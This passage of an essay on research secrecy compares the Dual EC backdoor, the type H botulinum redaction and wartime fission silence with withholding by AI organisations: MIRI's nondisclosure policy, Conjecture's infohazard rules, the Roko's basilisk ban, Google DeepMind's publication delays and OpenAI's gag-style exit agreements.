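Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, announced this at a conference in August 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They couldn't test the official Q because they didn't know the multiplier d, so they made their own Q from a multiplier they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the secret number. They didn't know how the official Q had been chosen, and they said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door.

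Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, told people not to use the algorithm under any circumstances, partly because it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly. He also wrote that NIST and the NSA should explain themselves. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC in the standard.

Some of the people writing the standard had been asking the same question for years. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, emailed Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, to ask where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the reply, which became public in 2014. Johnson wrote that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. An attacker needs that private key. He added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had rejected it and he "was not allowed to publicly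 discuss it". This was second-order secrecy about the change that would have removed the suspicion. According to Kelsey, the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

In September 2013, The New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in one of the company's products.

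According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC that September but did not publish the final standard without it until June 2015, almost eight years after the conference warning. Even then, NIST mentioned only concerns that the algorithm might contain a weakness.

Nobody has published d, so the evidence for the back door is still indirect. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected everyone else to avoid something so ugly and slow. I find this hard to reconcile with the agency paying a company to make it the default. The weakness was usable. Bernstein, his co-authors and other researchers put their own points into commercial security software, and in the easiest case a small cluster of computers recovered the secret number in under three seconds.

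### Botulinum "type H"

In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, which came from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis and are the most poisonous substances known. Scientists classify them from A to G by which antitoxin blocks them. None of the seven antitoxins protected mice from the new toxin, so the team called it type H.

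Stephen Arnon, who led the team, asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the papers without the toxin's gene sequence, because somebody might use it to make a weapon before there was an antitoxin. The journal normally requires sequences but made an exception. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, knew of no earlier life-science paper that had left something out for security reasons.

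Unlike IBM or the NSA, Arnon's team gave its reason openly, but nobody could check it. Connecticut Public (2014) reported that the laboratory was withholding the bacterium as well as the sequence, so other botulism researchers couldn't confirm that the toxin was new or look for ways to protect the public. In Scientific American, the virologist Ron Fouchier asked why the team hadn't waited to publish until it had an antitoxin. He also argued that other laboratories wouldn't recognise the strain from the published information if they came across it.

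An editorial in the journal had said that a US government committee had reviewed and approved the papers. The US health department soon contradicted this. Writing on its behalf in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) said that the government had not seen the manuscripts and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department also said that federal officials hadn't asked for the sequence to be withheld, according to GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014).

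Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin later tested the strain and found that an existing antitoxin completely blocked the toxin in mice and in nerve cells. By December 2014, a CDC official had said publicly that it didn't seem to be a new threat, and government scientists had published the sequence. The full results followed in June 2015. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, that the Californians had used an older military antitoxin that may have been weaker. She stressed that this was only her guess.

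The Californians were also partly right. A later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, reports that existing antitoxins work on this toxin but are 20 to more than 500 times less effective against it than against the standard types.

It is hard to say how much the secrecy delayed the correction. About 14 months passed between the first papers and the CDC's reassurance, and testing would have taken some of that time anyway. The decisive experiment was to mix the toxin with antitoxin and see whether mice survived. This required the bacterium but not the sequence. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board, thought the laboratory could have shared the strain earlier, perhaps even before publishing.

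The sequence would probably have helped as well. It shows that the toxin is a hybrid, and that the part that attaches to nerve cells closely resembles type A. That would have been a good reason to test type A antitoxin more thoroughly. Keim complained that other scientists had to sequence the genome again. He approved of leaving the sequence out of the journal but wanted researchers to be able to share such data confidentially, perhaps through a neutral third party or with a required release date.

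### The missing papers on nuclear fission

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, and physicists published about a hundred papers on fission over the following year. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, realised that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible and asked his colleagues abroad to stop publishing. The attempt collapsed when a group in Paris refused and published its measurements in the spring of 1939. In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists tried again. They set up a committee to review fission papers before publication, and authors voluntarily held back the sensitive ones without the journals telling their readers.

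In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium occasionally splits by itself, and an American journal printed a short notice about it. Early in 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flyorov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses, and nothing new on fission from any of the leading physicists in the field. He concluded from this silence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

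He was right, as the public learned in August 1945. But his letter may not have mattered much, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941.

Flyorov could make this inference because he knew which papers to expect in the journals. The war could explain a general shortage of physics papers, since many physicists had gone to work on radar. It did not explain as well why papers on fission, one of the liveliest subjects in physics, had disappeared while journals still printed papers on other subjects. To hide the gap, the Americans would have had to keep publishing harmless papers on fission. Similarly, a refusal to answer a question reveals nothing only if organisations without a secret also refuse some questions.

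The silence revealed that the work existed but still protected the details. Secrecy also tends to preserve errors, which in wartime can be its purpose. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor, and they kept the result to themselves. A German measurement the next year wrongly suggested that graphite wouldn't work, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the Germans down, but a published American result would have shown them their mistake, just as publishing the type H sequence might have helped to correct the Californians' mistake.

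### What could have told the cases apart

| Secret | What outsiders suspected | What emerged | Time from suspicion to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES tables | A back door | Protection against an unpublished attack | About 18 years |
| DES key | The NSA wanted it short | The NSA had persuaded IBM to shorten it | About 2 years |
| Dual EC constants | A back door | Leaked memos that pointed to one | 6 years |
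| Type H sequence | An unproven threat | An existing antitoxin worked | About 14 months |
| Fission papers | A bomb programme | A bomb programme | About 3 years |

The DES tables and the Dual EC constants looked very similar to outsiders. Both were unexplained numbers in a standard, the explanation was classified, and experts could describe a possible back door but couldn't show that anyone had built one. In 2007, someone who knew the history of DES could reasonably have argued for trusting Dual EC, because critics had also suspected a trap door in DES and the secret turned out to have made it stronger. The same agency issued the unexplained encryption warning of December 2026, so people can now cite either case as a precedent.

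An honest designer of Dual EC could easily have shown that he knew of no back door. Kelsey (2015) noted in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that the algorithm's two points, P and Q, can be chosen in a way that proves this. For example, a designer can put a public phrase through a standard scrambling function and turn the result into Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the designer has no practical way to make it produce a Q for which he knows the multiplier relating it to P. NIST's standards already included a procedure for this, and using it would not have revealed any secret.

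The committee did discuss the threat. Kelsey recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that generating new points in a checkable way was the obvious choice, but the threat didn't seem real and at least one company had already built a product around the existing points. The committee instead let users generate their own points, and as far as he knew nobody did. Bernstein and colleagues pointed out that software with its own points couldn't get government certification.

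IBM had no such easy way to clear itself. Random DES tables would have avoided suspicion but, according to the designers, would have been weaker. An outsider could therefore have asked whether the people keeping each secret had turned down an easy way to clear themselves. The answer counted against Dual EC in 2007 but would not have counted against the DES tables in 1976.

These four cases are too few and too biased a sample to show how often unexplained secrecy deserves trust. We know how they ended because academics rediscovered an attack, a contractor leaked documents, another laboratory tested a toxin and a bomb went off. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, and people rarely write about secrecy that turned out to be justified but uninteresting.

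## AI organisations that withheld research as hazardous

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its research secret. Two years later it announced that its main secret project had largely failed. MIRI had published its reasons for the policy, a former researcher later described the secrecy, and donors argued openly about whether to keep funding MIRI. Outsiders can therefore compare what MIRI expected from secrecy with what happened.

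MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In 2017 it started the research that it later kept secret.

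### MIRI's reasons

In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected the release to make AI safer.

He was open about the general direction of the work. MIRI wouldn't share technical details any time soon, he wrote, but it had "a good deal to say about this research on the meta level". Companies train most AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers slightly to reduce its errors. This can produce capable models that nobody fully understands. MIRI was looking for an alternative that people could understand and steer from the start. Its staff were also writing software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. In Pozen's terms this was a very shallow secret, since anyone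 could learn that it existed and roughly what it was about.

Soares gave several reasons for the policy, and only some were about danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and didn't help them much. He also thought researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to defend their intuitions to a wide audience. But he worried, too, that an insight into alignment might help people build more powerful AI.

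Soares compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower limit for every number in a calculation, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so whoever discovers it can safely tell everyone. Probability theory was central to the discovery of methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do this by itself. MIRI should spread its ideas widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might do harm if they were like probability theory. Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance which kind an idea would be.

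Soares wrote that many researchers at MIRI, including him, avoided thinking about ideas whose risks they hadn't yet considered. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming for longer. The evidence is weak, since people who enjoy a retreat may overrate what they achieved there, but the effect is plausible. MIRI's new policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was dangerous.

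An unpublished MIRI result might have been dangerous, unfinished or not worth writing up, so the secrecy doesn't show that MIRI had found things too dangerous to publish. Soares expected most outsiders to see no practical use in the work, and he wrote that the new methods wouldn't be used to sort cat pictures any time soon.

An organisation that stays silent about its research by default keeps dangerous results secret, but outsiders can't tell whether it has such results or none at all. A consistent Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist, has the same effect.

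Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and other researchers would benefit less from its work. He also wrote that he was describing his own thinking, not offering an argument that should convince any rational person in his position.

MIRI made an exception for Evan Hubinger, who announced when he joined after an internship at OpenAI that MIRI had agreed to let his research remain public by default. He wanted to collaborate with researchers elsewhere, but he would still check each result for possible harm before publishing it. One reply to his announcement described the policy as a way to help researchers, not to burden them with procedures, and said that a project could be public if everyone working on it thought it obviously should be.

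Other people in the field had mixed reactions to MIRI's secrecy. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it useful, if only because it would show the community what happens when an organisation withholds its research. Most commenters on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) were sympathetic. One called the policy very bad for building up the field but sensible for a group that cared only about research progress. Another pointed out that talented students prepare for years by reading an organisation's papers, so secrecy would leave future recruits less prepared. A doctoral student working on related problems said it would be frustrating to rediscover insights MIRI already had.

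### Secrecy among colleagues

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive about its research as its leaders grew more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon. Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques.)

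MIRI also told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone with a secret project to reveal that she had one. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive instead, who could introduce people doing similar work. This was second-order secrecy within a small organisation, since it concealed which researchers had secret projects. It resembles a policy of neither confirming nor denying, except that MIRI also tried to stop people from asking.

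In the discussion that followed, Taylor argued that the rule made no sense even on its own terms. It concealed only who had a secret project, and knowing that would not help anyone build an AI. Researchers could have said, "I'm working on something secret, but I can't tell you what." She concluded that the rule probably had another purpose, such as keeping people isolated from each other.

Her alternative would have revealed slightly more, since colleagues could have noticed who began keeping secrets at the same time. But MIRI had chosen to hire these colleagues, and they could have done little with the information, so the rule's small gain in secrecy does not look worth its drawbacks. Her conclusion about the rule's purpose is harder to accept, because nervous managers often adopt rules that are stricter than necessary.

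One commenter replied that this sort of secrecy is normal in military research, where people with security clearances often can't discuss a project with others in the same small group and can't admit that some projects exist. That is true, but they also have detailed rules about what is secret and can ask a superior when unsure. Another commenter had the impression that many researchers preferred to say nothing because it was easier than keeping track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor answered that the rule was mandatory.

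She also said the pressure went beyond particular projects, and that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive because discussing this openly would make it arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts elsewhere. She found it hard to object to such restrictions at the time because she would have had to talk publicly about the institution and what it didn't want people to say.

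Taylor had a severe mental health crisis in late 2017. She thought it resulted partly from spending more than a year among people who encouraged her to believe that ordinary writing could endanger the world. A psychiatrist who replied to her mostly blamed a different social circle, but admitted having no hard evidence for some of this. Outsiders can't settle what caused the crisis, but the cause has little bearing on whether she described the secrecy accurately.

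Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations. None of his examples concerned secrecy, and he neither disputed nor defended the rule against asking colleagues about their work. Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy in 2018, so her account covers only the beginning of the secret programme. Conditions may have changed after that.

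### What became of the secret research

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but said it was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

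Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the plan badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed. If the theory was flawed, other researchers should avoid it, but if the team made mistakes, a better team might succeed. Outsiders could not investigate which explanation was right, and no full technical account of the project seems to have appeared since.

MIRI kept publishing other work, but warned that this work was unrepresentative of its overall research. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you are considering. In 2021 Garrabrant published a new method for inferring the order of events from statistical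 patterns, and MIRI released long debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers.

At least one result seems to have been delayed for more ordinary reasons. In 2018 Soares said he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an AI system could justifiably trust a successor it builds. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", and said he wasn't spending much time writing papers. A year later, a supporter who believed him was still hoping to see the paper.

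In early 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said the organisation had begun putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time, so they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Secrecy is much less useful to an organisation trying to persuade the public. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

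Donors still have trouble judging MIRI's plans, though secrecy is no longer the main reason. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, someone writing on MIRI's behalf conceded that its past work was a poor guide to its future projects, because it intended to try things it had never tried. The writer suggested looking at the book to see how well MIRI could adapt.

### How donors judged work they could not read

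Starting in 2016, Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a background in finance, published a yearly review of AI safety organisations to help donors choose between them. Larks read what each group had published and compared it with the group's budget. This method stopped working for MIRI at the end of 2018, because MIRI had published very little of its recent research.

Larks thought that charlatans would take advantage of donors who fund anyone claiming to have important secrets, but that refusing to fund such people would give researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas. Larks thought MIRI was in just the sort of situation that might require extreme secrecy, but also considered less flattering explanations. MIRI might have had nothing worth publishing, its staff might have enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or they might have been hiding misconduct. Larks also knew that MIRI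 had withheld something for similar reasons in 2010 and never released it, and perhaps everyone had forgotten about it.

Larks considered three ways donors could deal with this secrecy. They could fund secret work only by people whose strict moral code they understood and trusted, but Larks didn't think that MIRI met this standard, or that many other organisations did. A few large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. If MIRI had such an arrangement, it hadn't told Larks. Donors could also hope that employees would leak evidence of misconduct but keep quiet about dangerous ideas.

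Larks had donated to MIRI for many years and admired its work, but decided not to give in 2018, mainly because of its lack of disclosure and partly because of its large budget and reserves. When MIRI later announced that the secret programme had been a disappointment, Larks wrote that this made little difference because Larks had never given MIRI much credit for the programme.

Larks counted only visible work, and so avoided paying for a project that failed. But Larks would have treated a secret project that was going very well the same way, so this approach protects donors from charlatans but also penalises careful researchers. Larks recognised this problem and had no solution.

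A supporter of MIRI who replied to the 2019 review thought secrecy had changed less than it seemed, because few outsiders had checked MIRI's work when it was public. Most academics ignored it, and the handful of researchers who engaged with it often said they didn't see why it would succeed. This supporter judged MIRI by how well its leaders reasoned about subjects that outsiders could follow, and took its admission of slow progress as a sign of honesty. Larks gave such admissions little weight, because organisations differ so much in how optimistic they sound.

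The supporter's method worked fairly well for judging honesty, since MIRI went on to admit a much bigger failure. It worked less well for choosing what to fund, because leaders can reason carefully and report truthfully about a project that doesn't work.

MIRI's largest donor in this period was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When MIRI's work was public, the foundation had asked experts to review it. The experts were unimpressed by the early papers, but the foundation increased its support after a favourable review of a paper on logical induction, which is about assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

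Open Philanthropy gave much less justification for its 2019 and 2020 grants. It said that it saw the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI much as it had before, and that a committee had set the amounts by combining its members' judgements. Smaller donors couldn't tell from this whether anyone on the committee had seen the secret research, so they couldn't treat the grants as the kind of endorsement that Larks wanted. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy contributed $4.38 million in 2020, about two-thirds of the support that MIRI listed for that year.

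Larks eventually had to withhold information too. The 2018 review listed Larks's personal ties, including friends at ten of the organisations and a past summer fellowship at MIRI. In 2021 Larks reported having acquired many conflicts of interest, and said that another ethical obligation prevented the disclosure of some of them. Readers should therefore assume that Larks could have a conflict with any organisation in the review.

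Including every organisation in the warning was an honest way to handle second-order secrecy, because Larks admitted to the restriction without revealing which organisations it concerned. But readers could no longer tell which verdicts to doubt more than others, and Larks would have had to write much the same warning whether there were two hidden conflicts or twenty. Readers could still check what Larks wrote about published papers by reading them. They had to rely on Larks's judgement of secret research, so the warning was more damaging there.

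### Conjecture's written rules

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in London in 2022, tried to set more precise rules for its secrecy. It published them that year in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, partly to encourage other organisations to collaborate and partly so that people could hold it to them. The company was mainly worried about leaking discoveries that would speed up the development of powerful AI.

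Under the policy, staff label every project as secret, private or public. Only particular individuals may know about a secret project. Selected groups, such as the whole company or a partner organisation, may know about a private one. Staff may tell anyone about a public project, but should still use their discretion. Staff who aren't sure what they can say ask the project's leader or a coordinator the company has appointed to handle information hazards.

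Suppose that Ines, the researcher in the earlier example who found a way to train AI models for a tenth of the cost, worked under these rules. Her discovery would be secret, but she would know exactly which colleagues she could discuss it with. If one of them wanted to bring in another engineer, he would know whom to ask, and nobody would have to pretend that there was no secret.

A secret is easier to keep when fewer people know it. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, and one person's slip doesn't affect another's, a group of five has a 77% chance of keeping it, compared with 21% for a group of thirty.

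Publishing the rules for secrecy opens them to debate, as Dennis Thompson wanted for government secrecy, but outsiders still can't see how staff label particular research. Conjecture was a business as well as a safety organisation, and a method that speeds up AI development is usually also worth money. Its staff could have marked such a method as secret for safety or for commercial advantage, and the label would not have shown which.

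### The case for withholding by default

The best argument for these policies is that a researcher can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. Suppose, hypothetically, that publishing a result does 1 unit of good if it is harmless and 20 units of damage if it helps people build dangerous AI. The researchers could wait a year, learn which it is, and publish only if it is harmless, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 30%.

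If there is a 10% chance that the result is dangerous, publishing immediately is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 units on average, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 1.5%, so delaying can make sense even when researchers think their work is probably safe.

This assumes that they will learn the answer and that someone will look at the result again. If they never learn the answer and never publish, waiting has no benefit, and they should publish immediately unless the chance of danger is above about 5%. A delay can easily become permanent. MIRI, for example, may have forgotten the result it withheld in 2010. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that the later MIRI released something, the less time others would have to build on it.

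Supporters of secrecy also point out that far more people, with much more money, work on making AI powerful than on making it safe. If a discovery is useful to both groups, the larger group will probably exploit it faster. This argument is strongest for a discovery like Ines's, which any developer could use immediately, and weaker for abstract theory, which most developers ignore.

### Millidge's objections and MIRI's record

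Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had worked at Conjecture, criticised strict secrecy about AI research in 2023. He argued that researchers who keep their work secret miss the outside criticism that would expose their mistakes, and so overrate how new and powerful their ideas are. He also thought that secrecy relies on a mistaken picture of science, in which a lone genius makes a discovery that nobody else would have made. Several groups often approach the same idea at once, so withholding it may keep it from others for only a few months.

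Millidge's other main concern was status. People who know a secret seem important, so others may want to join them. Those with access can also dismiss a critic by saying she would agree if she knew what they knew. She has no good reply, since she can't check whether this is true.

MIRI's record partly supports Millidge's point about criticism. Its researchers spent about three years on an approach that its leaders then abandoned without knowing why it had failed. Outside experts might have spotted the problem earlier, or at least helped to explain it afterwards. But Millidge's case is weakened because MIRI's earlier public work had attracted few such experts, and because its leaders did eventually notice the failure, stop the project and say so publicly.

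The evidence on status is also mixed. Taylor described a group whose members saw themselves as unusually important to the future of the world. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted advanced AI was coming soon, she must think she was a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. That is close to what Millidge warned about. But Taylor thought people can need a sense of special purpose to attempt hard things, and she didn't attribute this atmosphere to secrecy alone. MIRI's leaders also gave up much of whatever prestige the secret project had brought them when they admitted it had failed. If prestige had been their main aim, they could have kept hinting at progress.

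In 2023, a group of anonymous reviewers criticised Conjecture for engaging too little with outside researchers and missing valuable feedback. They also thought poorly of its research. These criticisms fit Millidge's argument, but a company can ignore outsiders without having a secrecy policy.

MIRI had predicted what secrecy would cost, so its predictions can be compared with what outsiders saw.

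| Cost that MIRI expected | What outsiders could see by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Harder recruitment | Eight more research staff in the two years to late 2019, against a goal of about ten |
| Harder fundraising | Larks stopped donating, but cash and pledges reached about $30 million |
| Less useful criticism | The main project failed, and its leaders didn't know why |
| Less benefit to other researchers | A student worried about repeating MIRI's work |

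Recruitment and fundraising went better than MIRI had feared, but secrecy may still have done harm. The hiring figure includes a year before the policy began, and most of the engineers had left by the end of 2021. Much of the money came from large cryptocurrency donations. MIRI was also already well known and had the support of a major foundation. A new group with no published work would probably have had far more trouble.

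The table omits a less visible drawback of secrecy. Someone close to the field advised a job-hunting friend not to accept secrets lightly, because a person who knows even one may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all. She has to check each remark in case it gives something away, and she can't always explain why she believes what she does. The field may then lose her views on many subjects that were never secret.

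Some of the policy's drawbacks are visible, but nobody outside MIRI can say whether it prevented any harm. The project failed to achieve its aim, but a failed attempt to build safer AI could still have produced ideas useful for building more powerful AI. Soares had claimed only that it was "not unreasonable to be anxious" about this.

### The banned basilisk

MIRI made its policy before anyone outside had seen the research. Yudkowsky had a harder problem in July 2010, when he tried to suppress an idea that had already been posted publicly on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that he had founded.

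A user called Roko suggested that a future AI, built to do as much good as possible, might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped create it. The expectation of punishment would give them a reason to help. The AI would have no reason to punish people who had never heard the argument, since a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. If the argument was right, reading it put a person in danger. People later named the argument Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

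Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change what they did in the past, so it has little reason to punish them. Roko's argument relied on unusual assumptions about how such an AI would make decisions, and most people who have considered it don't find it convincing.

Yudkowsky rebuked Roko angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea on the forum for about five years, without giving readers a proper explanation. He later said he hadn't believed the argument. He said he had objected to Roko publicly posting an idea that Roko himself thought was harmful to read, and had worried that someone might find a version that worked.

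The ban made the idea more interesting. Many outsiders assumed that the forum's members were terrified of it, and journalists wrote about it for years, until it became one of the best-known things about LessWrong. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. The ban also stopped the people who best understood the argument from explaining on the forum what was wrong with it, so someone who came across it elsewhere and was frightened had more trouble finding reassurance.

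Yudkowsky could have deleted the post and given a dull but truthful reason, such as that it had upset some readers and relied on a bad argument. That would probably have attracted less attention.

### Delayed papers at Google DeepMind

AI companies may also have commercial reasons to withhold research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The company held back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

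One employee said Google DeepMind had stopped research that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than competitors' models. The employee also said it had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. Someone close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses and said it regularly published such papers after telling the affected companies.

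A six-month delay could make sense for a paper on a new way to attack AI models, since developers need time to fix them. But nobody can patch a cheaper training method, so a paper on one is about as hazardous after the delay as before it. The delay does protect the company's lead over its competitors, so the commercial explanation fits such papers better.

The two motives can also apply to the same paper. Ines's discovery would be worth a fortune to Google DeepMind, and withholding it might slow a dangerous race. An executive who cared only about safety and one who cared only about profit would both keep it secret, so outsiders could not infer the motive from the decision. Outsiders can learn more from papers on which the motives conflict. A study showing that Gemini is less safe than its rivals would embarrass the company but help the public, and it would rarely give anyone a dangerous new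 ability. If the employee's account is right, the company chose to protect its reputation in at least one such case.

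## Agreements that forbid mentioning the agreement

MIRI and Conjecture announced their secrecy and gave reasons for it. Other AI organisations have relied on contracts, which people may sign without agreeing with the terms because they would lose too much by refusing. If the contract also forbids mentioning it, a signer can't explain that her silence isn't her choice.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

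In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had jointly led a team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Sutskever left a warm message, while Leike's first one said only "I resigned." Former employees wouldn't talk, so outsiders guessed. Perhaps the company had forced the two men out, or perhaps they were protesting against a dangerous secret project. (A few days later, Leike said he was worried that OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety.)

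Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, attributed former employees' silence to an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, which she had seen. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

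A second article by Piper in Vox, based on leaked documents, described how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and the company resisted. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing could affect the employee's equity. When one man refused to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat. The new papers barred him, unless he signed, from future tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. He would still own his stake but might never be able to sell it.

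The ban on mentioning the agreement made former employees' silence look like contentment. Suppose 100 people leave a company and 40 of them have serious criticisms. Half of those critics, 20 people, would speak publicly if there were no agreement, but only one does because of it. Outsiders who have never heard of the agreement will assume that one public critic means about two critics in total, and that the other 98 people left happily. Listeners in Dye's model make the same mistake if they wrongly believe everyone is free to speak.

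The secrecy clause made the secret deep. If staff could have said "I signed something and can't comment", it would have been shallow, and journalists would have known what to ask about. But the clause covered only people who signed, so someone who refused could reveal the secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He declined to sign and publicly confirmed that this had meant giving up probably a huge sum.

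OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then apologised for the provision and said he hadn't known about it. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

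The leaked documents make these statements hard to accept as they stand. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days or lose the equity. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that held the equity, and those papers allowed OpenAI to take it back. An executive can sign papers without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that Altman knew. In April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), twelve former employees asked a judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, disputed Altman's account of what he had known.

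### Who was free to speak?

Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also promised to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing a majority of past employees. In a memo seen by CNBC, the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

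Outsiders couldn't easily check that OpenAI had kept its promise, because anyone it hadn't released was still forbidden to say so. Some people it had released also felt unable to say that they had been. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. Announcing the release would have revealed the agreement, so this person said nothing in public until the company gave permission, which it did when asked.

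Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, had a different doubt about her release. It came in an informal email, but the original agreement required any change to be in a document signed by both sides.

Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone it had promised to. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the change all told her afterwards that they had been released, and she had heard from no one the company had left out. If OpenAI had released only half of its former staff, the chance that six people picked at random had all been released would be about 2%. If it had released 90%, the chance would be 53%. Her evidence is therefore strong against a sham release, but it can't rule out a few exceptions, and people who talk to journalists aren't a random sample.

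The release also left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former AI company staff, mostly from OpenAI but some from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. It called on companies developing the most advanced AI to protect employees who raise concerns about risk. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press coverage of the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the charges might have been so thin because the signatories' agreements prevented them from saying more. The group may instead have had little more to report, and readers had no way to tell which explanation was correct.

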